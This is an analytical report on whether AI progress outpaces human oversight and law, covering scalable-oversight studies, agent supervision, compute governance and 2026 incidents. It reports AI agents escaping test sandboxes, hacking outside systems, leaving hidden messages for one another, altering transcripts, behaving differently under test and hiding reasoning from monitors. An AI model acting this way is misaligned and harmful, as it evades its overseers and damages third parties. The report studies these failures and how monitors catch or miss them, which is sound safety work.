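METR ran a harder test using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that six AI models started from the volunteers' 78th record, with up to $10,000 to spend per run, and the best two improved on it by only 1% and 1.5%. People needed about $2,500 of work for each 1%. Newer models may do better, but this contrast is what we would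 expect if good ideas get harder to find for AI researchers as well.

The evidence for a speed-up at Anthropic is fairly strong, and it is reasonable to think AI caused most of it, but a doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion.

### Do scarce chips limit the feedback?

The better extra research labour can substitute for computing power, the less a shortage of chips for experiments would limit the feedback.

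Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, provide a formula that makes the disagreement concrete:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is their productivity. The model uses an α of 0.2, because research organisations pay about 80% of the value they produce to staff. It fits the history of the field fairly well. Computing power doubled about every two years for decades, while AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years.

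If α is 0.2, a company that multiplies its research workforce by 100 on the same chips gets about 40 times the output. But leading AI companies spend far more on chips than an ordinary research organisation spends on equipment. If α is 0.8 for them, the same increase in workforce gives only 2.5 times the output. The formula also assumes that extra labour always helps a little. If every idea needed its own full-sized training run, the extra researchers would add nothing, because they would be waiting for chips.

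Those who expect chips to matter less point out that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. For example, they fit scaling laws to small models and use them to predict how large ones will perform. AI that chooses experiments well, as Claude did in *TasteVal*, also gets more from each chip. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and the NanoGPT volunteers said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

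AI companies also have to divide their chips between research and serving customers. According to Transformer, a training run of 10^27 operations in early 2025 would probably have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

METR saw no sign at Anthropic that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study. A shortage would probably slow the feedback rather than stop it, because companies keep buying chips. Chan and colleagues want developers to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would let outsiders estimate how far one can replace another.

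## Does human supervision fall behind as machines improve?

People already miss many of the errors AI systems make, and one of the main monitoring methods works less well on some newer systems than on older ones. But nobody has measured how fast supervision improves, so the 24-month doubling time in the first model above is a guess.

The evidence is more useful for showing how supervision fails than for showing whether it falls behind as machines improve. A machine can act before anyone can react, produce more than anyone can check, or do work that its supervisors can't judge. A remedy for one may not help with the others. For instance, slowing a machine down doesn't help a supervisor who couldn't understand its work at any speed.

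### Weaker AI supervising stronger AI

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods of supervising a system that is better at the task than its supervisor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) tested some of these methods in four games between AI models, where one side supervised and the other tried to defeat the supervision. The study paired weak and strong models in both roles and gave each model a chess-style skill rating for each role. It then compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers.

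On Chatbot Arena, as in chess, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. For a gap of that size, Engels and colleagues projected how often supervision would succeed:

| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two AI systems argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
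| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

The games differed in which side gained more from general ability. In Debate and Wargames, better models made better supervisors, while skill at defeating supervision hardly changed. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the supervisors improved faster. The side hiding something gained more only in Backdoor Code, where stronger models won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked, not because they hid them better. These results give some support to the claim that supervision can improve along with the machines, as long as the supervisor is also a recent model. People don't get better with each new model, so Mafia is the worrying game for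 human supervisors, because stronger models were better at avoiding detection in it.

The projections already assume that supervisors work in the best possible way. A trusted model may check a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, but every check has to succeed. If each of five checks is 90% reliable, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

Engels and colleagues also give a formula that connects supervision to the rate of improvement. Suppose people must bring each new generation of AI under supervision, they fail 5% of the time, and a single failure means permanent loss of control. Their chance of still being in control falls below half after 14 generations. That takes 14 years if a new generation arrives every year, but only three and a half years if one arrives every three months, even though supervision is equally reliable in both cases.

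The supervisors in these games were all models, not humans. Nobody rushed them or gave them too much to read, so they lost because the task was difficult. The models date from 2025 or earlier and played roles that the researchers assigned, and the escape in Wargames happened in a story that another model narrated. The figures for large gaps come from extending fitted lines, which may not stay straight for much more capable systems.

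### People who check AI with AI's help

Early results with human supervisors were encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people could consult an unreliable AI assistant about difficult questions. They did substantially better than the assistant did alone, and better than they did without it.

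Pairing a person with an AI doesn't usually seem to produce better results than the better of the two would alone. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, by Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues, in which the pairs did worse on average. Pairing tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better.

A supervisor can make a good system less accurate. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets five wrong. Its supervisor overrules ten answers, only two of which were wrong. She corrects two mistakes but introduces eight, so 11 answers are wrong instead of five. As the system improves, more of the answers she doubts will be right. Her supervision may still be worthwhile if one of the two mistakes she caught would have caused a disaster, but a study that only counts correct answers wouldn't measure that benefit.

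Debate is one way to make difficult answers easier to judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of debate on 507 people. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true claim and a false one, read an argument about them and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general subject.

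People who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly 41.3% of the time before reading it and 57.6% afterwards. Those who heard from a single AI adviser, which might be defending either claim, showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Groups did best when the researchers combined their members' judgments by weighted voting, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

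Debate helped, but people who read one were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Reading a debate also takes time, so anyone with thousands of answers to check would want an AI judge. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

The obstacle was again the difficulty of the task, because the judges knew little about the subjects. The experiment doesn't show whether more capable debaters would help the true side or the false side more. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that supports both possibilities, because larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but also became better critics.

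### Supervising agents that write code

Programmers probably have more practice than anyone else at supervising AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six small programming tasks and an agent to do them with. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automatic tests, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, the researchers had planted a mistake that the tests didn't detect. The instructions warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

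The participants corrected 28 of 71 planted mistakes, or 39%. When they missed a mistake, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five 79% of the time. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

People could take as long as they liked over a single short function, so neither speed nor volume explains these results. Difficulty explains some of them, since advanced programmers corrected 57% of the mistakes and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Attention also mattered. Participants' success rate rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions turned out. They caught half of the planted mistakes that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. That last figure is weak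 evidence because it comes from six people, but it fits interviews in which some users said they stop checking once an agent seems to be doing well.

If this is right, better agents could make their supervisors less careful. A supervisor who sees her agent fail in one task out of five is reminded every day to pay attention, but if it fails in one task out of 500, she may go months without a reminder. The net effect could still be good. If an agent makes a tenth as many mistakes and its supervisor misses twice as large a share of them, a fifth as many get through. The experiment couldn't test this, because the researchers decided how often the agent would fail.

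Better displays may not be enough for people to supervise agents well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people checked a record of an agent's steps. With the existing display, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate.

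These were all experiments, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most research on oversight either uses artificial tasks like these or is purely conceptual. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of real interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code normally asks for permission before each action, but a user can tell it to go ahead without asking. New users gave this blanket approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

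Anthropic thinks that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now let it work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible. Inside the company, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the interruption rate doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. In about a third of interruptions, people supplied corrections or missing technical details, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

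The number of actions already limits this kind of supervision. People had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, partly because people don't want to approve thousands of steps one at a time. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in a sample of a million. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see any checks its customers carried out elsewhere. The data also end in early 2026, so they don't cover the agents people use now.

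According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Nearly all the requests may be reasonable, or people may be clicking without reading. The programmer Simon Willison believes confirmation fatigue is real and that asking users for constant approval won't make agents safe. He prefers Anthropic's "auto mode", in which an automatic checker blocks actions that look dangerous, but points out that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

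The same problem of volume arises when people review finished code. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic used to spend an hour a day reading her colleagues' code. Now that they produce eight times as much, reading it all would take her entire working day, so she has to skim, sample or leave some of it to AI. At Google DeepMind, people still contributed to most code changes in October, but someone can contribute to a change without checking it carefully. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, recommends establishing how reliable human oversight is, as with any other check.

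### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI found the first clues that its own models were responsible on 18 and 19 July, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Anthropic took longer. Its models entered other organisations' systems during tests, the earliest in January and April, but it did not discover this until late July and August.

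Speed contributed to the OpenAI incident. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. But the warnings had come weeks earlier. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the messages, and the staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the test. People therefore had time to act, but misjudged what they were seeing.

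OpenAI also had a monitor that it wasn't using. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence than a live detection would be, because warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. But it suggests that supervision failed partly because nobody had switched the monitor on, which is easier to fix than a limit on human ability.

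At Anthropic, the main obstacle was the number of records to review. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. That search missed a set of records containing a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, which would take one person about 4,000 working years to read at one a minute. An automatic scan reduced them to 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the first four. The supervisors therefore depended on the same family of models they were investigating.

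The two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach in July hadn't noticed anything either. An automatic check was much faster. When one of the models published a harmful software package on a public website, the site's security system removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 computers had installed and run it.

Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied most closely. The monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which checks a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the incident that worried Anthropic most because it treated as true the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

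All of these incidents happened in security tests with the usual safeguards off, so they don't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. They also don't show how long a more capable system could avoid detection if it tried. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. At OpenAI, the evaluator METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, according to Henry, and it couldn't rule out more skillful alterations that it had missed.

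### Looking inside the model

Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. This works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters, and newer models seem to need to write down less of it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the most direct evidence that a method of supervision can get worse as models improve. The cause is unwritten reasoning rather than the speed or volume of the output, so giving people more time to read wouldn't help.

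Tests can also become less informative. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Tests can therefore make a model look better or worse behaved than it is in real use. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

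Researchers hope to avoid both problems by examining the numbers inside a model as it works. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe this internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the words must have carried. When they used the method on Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

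But training rewards a description for helping the second copy and doesn't directly reward it for being true or easy to understand, so a fluent description could mislead a supervisor. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors, but Lindsey wrote on 3 December that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute said on 2 December that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

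These tools may or may not improve faster than models learn to work without written reasoning. The comparisons so far cover too few generations of models to establish a trend.

### When trading outran people

In financial markets, supervisors were too slow during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The market regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, explains how the crash developed. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

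As the price fell, high-speed trading programs began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:28, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. Nobody could have understood the situation, agreed on a halt and ordered one during those 14 seconds, but the exchange had set the rule in advance. In the delay model, such a pause stops the deviation from growing while the slower correction catches up.

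The pause helped, but it covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling, some to a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. People were too slow to prevent the bad trades but could still undo many of them.

Such events are common on a smaller scale. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues counted 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than a second and a half. They noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that she is in trouble. Many of the events were over sooner than that, and they concluded that at this timescale machines were trading with one another without human involvement. Yet markets kept working through thousands of these events, so a process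 can be too fast for people to intervene without leading to a lasting loss of control.

Trading programs are a poor guide to more capable systems in one important respect, because they weren't trying to get round the pause and all their orders for the contract had to go through the exchange's computer. A five-second halt also helps only if people can understand the problem once trading has stopped.

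### A thousand targets in a day

In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the American military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds on average, although many teams can work at the same time. If a proper check takes one person an hour, about 42 people have to be checking targets at any given time. A campaign this large strains supervision because there are so many decisions to check, even if no single decision is too fast or too difficult.

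One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to a June report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

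The public record therefore doesn't show whether AI recommended the school as a target, how long anyone spent checking it, or whether a slower campaign would have spared it. Supervision would also have failed differently under each suggested cause. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer who looked only at the same old file would have approved the strike however much time she had. If people ignored warnings, they had the information they needed and failed to act on it, much as OpenAI's staff did in June. The number of targets would be to blame only if it left people too little time to check the file against newer evidence or follow up the warnings.

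The strike is also weak evidence about what better targeting systems would do. A more accurate system might make fewer mistakes per strike, but it might also encourage commanders to approve more strikes with less checking. People have to catch a mistaken target before the missile hits it, whereas an exchange can cancel a bad trade after the market closes. The Pentagon's findings could show whether anyone had a realistic chance to catch the mistake at Minab.

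## Can laws and institutions adapt, or slow the machines down?

Some institutions have changed their rules for AI within months, but those with power over its developers usually take years. Governments probably have the means to slow the technology down at present, because training the most capable systems takes scarce chips in very large buildings. But better methods keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs.

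### Why laws fall behind machines

In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn called the delay between a change in technology and the change in law or custom that it makes necessary "cultural lag". His most detailed example was industrial accidents in the United States. Under the old law, an injured worker had to sue his employer for negligence, and he could lose if a fellow worker had caused the accident. This worked tolerably on farms and in small workshops, where accidents were few. Ogburn judged that railways and factories had made it inadequate sometime between 1850 and 1870. Most states did not adopt workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers without a lawsuit, until about 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years. He estimated that 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910.

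The end of this lag is easy to date, but its start is a matter of judgement. No state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, and 40 of the 48 had one by 1920. Ogburn counted from 1870, but he had no accident figures for that year, so he applied a 1913 rate to the 1870 workforce. Counting from 1884, when Germany already had a compensation scheme, would give a lag of about 30 years. On either count, most of the delay came before the first state acted.

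Osborne argues in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist* that nobody can measure, falsify or replicate Ogburn's hypothesis. Even Brinkman and Brinkman, who defend the hypothesis, quote the complaint that a theory with "lags" in it can fit almost any facts. The complaint seems too harsh for workmen's compensation, where one can count laws and deaths. But it is a fair objection to a general rule, because Ogburn's examples don't establish a speed at which societies adapt.

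David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a different difficulty in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what harm it will do. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". For example, a city in 1910 could easily have planned its streets around trams, but nobody there had seen how bad car traffic could get. By 1960 the traffic jams were familiar to everyone, but half the city's residents lived in places they could reach only by car.

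Collingridge's evidence came from case studies, including nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle. He found that technologies are hard to correct when they take a long time to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital and depend on special infrastructure. He therefore recommended taking small steps, keeping fixed costs low and keeping alternatives available. His cases explain well how people get stuck with a bad decision, but they can't show how often this happens because he chose them for being large and inflexible.

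In 2011, the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that technology is speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts are slowing down, which lawyers call the "pacing problem". Some laws are also written as if conditions won't change. In 1990, the US Congress tied a set of air pollution duties to the ozone limit then in force. The Environmental Protection Agency changed the limit in 1997, and the duties no longer made sense. A 1958 law banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon suspected that about half of all chemicals would do so at very high doses, but Congress didn't update the law until 1996.

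Marchant relied mainly on examples like these and on expert opinion, but other researchers have tested his claim that lawmaking is slowing down. American scholars call the alleged slowdown in agency rulemaking "ossification". *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* covered all federal agencies that wrote rules between 1983 and 2006, and its results "largely disconfirm" the idea. Agencies issued many rules, fairly quickly. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes an earlier study of 150 environmental rules, in which White House review had hardly any connection with how long a rule took. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and found that these agencies also issue many rules, although leaders have some reason to describe their own agencies as productive.

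*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply to Yackee and Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), argues that the views of people who know an agency's work are a better test of when rulemaking takes too long, and that a great many of them see a serious problem. Both sides could be right, since an agency could issue 200 minor rules on time and still take ten years over one major rule.

European figures don't show a slowdown either. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), laws that the European Union agreed at first reading took an average of 17 months in the 2019–24 parliamentary term and 18 months in the term before.

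Lawmaking is slow, but the evidence that it is getting slower is weak. *Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter?* (Aspray and Doty, 2023) collects 12 arguments for the view that technology outpaces policy and seven criticisms of it. Machines could become harder to control even if lawmaking stays at the same slow pace. If a law always takes 17 months to pass, computing power doubles once in that time when its doubling time is 17 months, and more than three times when its doubling time is five months.

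### Legal timetables beside doubling times

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Council of the EU gave final approval 37 months later, in May 2024. That is more than twice the average time for a law agreed at first reading. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025. Most of its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire, were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

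In the United States, the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, notes that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

Britain wants an international agreement sooner. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The announcement followed the AI Security Institute's letter to the prime minister.

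Epoch AI's figure for training compute, a doubling every 5.2 months, gives a rough sense of how much can change in these periods:

| Process | Months | Doublings of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| British plan, from announcement to the end of 2027 | 13 | 2.5 |
| Average EU law agreed at first reading, 2019–24 | 17 | 3.3 |
| SAFE AI Act, from passage to the start of most measures | 18 | 3.5 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to duties for general-purpose models | 51 | 10 |
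| EU AI Act, from proposal to the original date for high-risk uses | 63 | 12 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to the postponed date for high-risk uses | 79 | 15 |

How quickly a law goes out of date depends on how it is written, not only on how much computing power grows. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If better methods cut the necessary computation to a third each year, a model as capable as one that needed 10^25 operations in 2024 would need only about 10^24 in 2026, well below the threshold. A British bill would require providers of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and that duty will mean the same after another twelve doublings of computing power.

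General wording has a drawback too. Britain wants four principles in the Manchester Compact, one of which is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. That principle won't go out of date, but it won't restrain anyone until governments agree on how to check whether it is being followed. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

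Some lawyers think haste is the greater danger. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who rush to govern a new technology may sacrifice the durability and generality of law, including its application to everyone alike. The AI Act offers some support for patience, because its 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while legislators were still working on the text, and they added such rules before passing it. A faster legislature would have passed a law without rules for the models behind ChatGPT and similar products. It could have amended that law later, but Marchant's food additive case suggests that a legislature may not return to a subject for a long time.

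### Rules that changed within months

Scientific publishing has adapted to AI much faster than legislatures have. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. arXiv described the limit as a stopgap in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. One month is too little to judge by, but the limit probably affects only the most prolific researchers. A team of five can still post ten papers a month if its members take turns submitting.

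STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted more ambitious rules for 2027 because its committee thought AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, their names and submissions are public, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. By November the public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in recent years.

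These rules therefore haven't reduced the volume, but the video could still make supervision easier by moving some of the work from the reviewer to the author. If an author spends three hours preparing an explanation and a reviewer can tell in ten minutes that the author doesn't understand the proof, the reviewer avoids a long struggle with it. This works only while a person has to give the explanation, and it tests the author's understanding rather than the paper's correctness.

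Governments can also act quickly when they don't need to pass a law. According to The Star, the AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and the heads of three AI companies. He announced its creation that November. The institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. But the institute has no regulatory power, and companies don't tell its researchers how they train their best models.

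So far, quick adaptations have come mostly from bodies that control their own admissions or rely on cooperation. A conference can enforce a new rule at once because it can refuse any paper that breaks it, and the AI Security Institute can do the same with testing a model because the developer has agreed to let it in. A government that wants to stop an unwilling company usually has to pass legislation first, and the company may then challenge the law in court.

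### Is the pace a choice?

The pacing problem is the question of whether law can keep up with technology, taking technology's speed as given. *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) objects that this framing makes technology look like an outside force acting on society, when people shape it too. The objection is strong for AI. Training compute has grown so fast mainly because companies have spent more on it, and they could spend less.

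Governments are unusually well placed to influence that spending. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a handful of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and that these factories depend on a few suppliers for memory and the machines that print circuits. A new way of making chips has historically taken decades to mature. Most of the world's AI computing power also sits in relatively few large data centres.

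Governments can pass laws in the time it takes to build a large data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre using a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes, takes 2.1 years to build. An average EU law started on the same day as construction would pass about eight months before the data centre was finished, while the AI Act would have passed a year after.

*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the industry needed to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The next day, President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had warned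 in July that AI must not evade human control.

Agreeing that AI is dangerous is far from agreeing to slow down. When Anthropic delayed the next stage of its latest model by six weeks in November, it gave up little, since training compute grows by only about a fifth in that time. A much longer delay would let competitors overtake it. Countries have the same problem, so Barnett argues that lasting restraint must be international and that each side must be able to verify what the other does. The United States and the Soviet Union managed this with nuclear weapons despite deep distrust, through treaties that allowed inspections of sensitive sites. But it is harder for an inspector to tell what a chip is calculating than to count missiles.

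### How the facilities shrink

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what such an agreement might look like. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip. People could keep using existing models. The agreement would work only if inspectors could find every facility capable of training a dangerous model.

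Better algorithms make this harder. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60. Faster chips also make it harder, because fewer of them can do the same work, but Barnett is more concerned about chips spreading to places where nobody tracks them.

Suppose that training a dangerous model today takes 100,000 chips running for three months, and that inspectors monitor every site with more than 1,000 chips. The table shows how many of the newest chips would do the same job in the same time. The middle column assumes that chip speed doubles every 1.3 years, as it has for Nvidia's best data-centre chips.

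| Years from now | Methods improve threefold a year | The same, with faster chips | Methods improve sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 3,800 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 750 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 150 | 1 |

The job drops below the inspectors' limit after about 4.2 years in the first case, 2.8 years in the second and 13 months in the third. Governments could respond by monitoring every site with more than 100 chips. In the second case, that would add only 17 months, and they would have many more sites to inspect, including universities and ordinary companies. Hardware progress therefore makes control harder whether or not it makes the best AI systems more capable.

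Barnett notes that a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Training also leaves many copies on many machines, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Governments therefore have their best chance to control a dangerous model before anyone trains it.

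They may not recognise that moment. Barnett thinks there is no clear point of no return, because nobody can say in advance what a model will be able to do or how many untracked chips are too many. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and Barnett partly shares his answer, which is to keep options open. This would include fitting new chips with location trackers and encouraging small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. But Collingridge preferred many small units because a mistake in one is easy to correct, whereas Barnett wants chips to stay in a few large data centres, where inspectors can find them.

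The argument is persuasive about the direction of change, but it can't give a date because the longest estimate of the window is four times the shortest. It also assumes that a capability is equally dangerous whenever somebody acquires it. If a model can break into today's hospital computers, and only three companies can train one like it for the next four years, hospitals have four years to fix the flaws it would use. Those fixes can make the model much less dangerous by the time a small group can afford it. Adaptation would help less against a model that could improve itself or design a disease for which there was no vaccine.

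### Would a slowdown store up progress?

Critics of a slowdown object that progress would build up during it and arrive all at once when governments lifted the restrictions. Shulman and Sandberg's "hardware overhang" is a version of this, in which computing power accumulates before the software is ready.

How much training runs could grow when a freeze ends depends on what governments restrict. Suppose they freeze the size of training runs for three years but leave chipmakers and researchers alone. If developers' computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the current rate for new chip sales, they would have about 16 times as much by the end. If methods also improved threefold a year, each chip could do 27 times as much. The largest training run could then jump to the equivalent of about 420 times its previous size on the day the freeze ended. Without the freeze, developers would have reached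 that scale in yearly steps of 7.5-fold and could have tested a new generation of models at each step.

Slowing chip production instead would avoid much of this, because the 16-fold surplus of computing power would never exist, but the 27-fold improvement in methods could still build up. Scarcity would also give developers a stronger reason to look for methods that need fewer chips, and those methods would help small, hidden facilities as much as large ones. Barnett expects that governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Verifying compliance with those restrictions would be harder than counting chips, and harder still once AI systems could do the research themselves.

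OpenAI's recent history is a rough test of whether developers can save up research progress and apply it later. If its pretraining loss began falling faster in 2026 because the company applied two years of accumulated research at once, the critics are right that a pause can end in a sudden jump in progress. But OpenAI was free to buy more chips and run large experiments throughout, which a government slowdown might prevent. Some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so after three years without large training runs, developers would probably find that some of their accumulated ideas didn't work.

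The delay would still have some value even if capability later returned to its old path. In the model with two doubling times, the ratio of capability to supervision would end up where it would have been anyway, but it would stay lower in the meantime, and people would have three years to study systems that weren't changing every few months. If they used that time to improve supervision faster than they otherwise would have, the gain would last. If they just waited for the freeze to end, they would face a much larger jump in capability with methods they had tested only on weaker systems.

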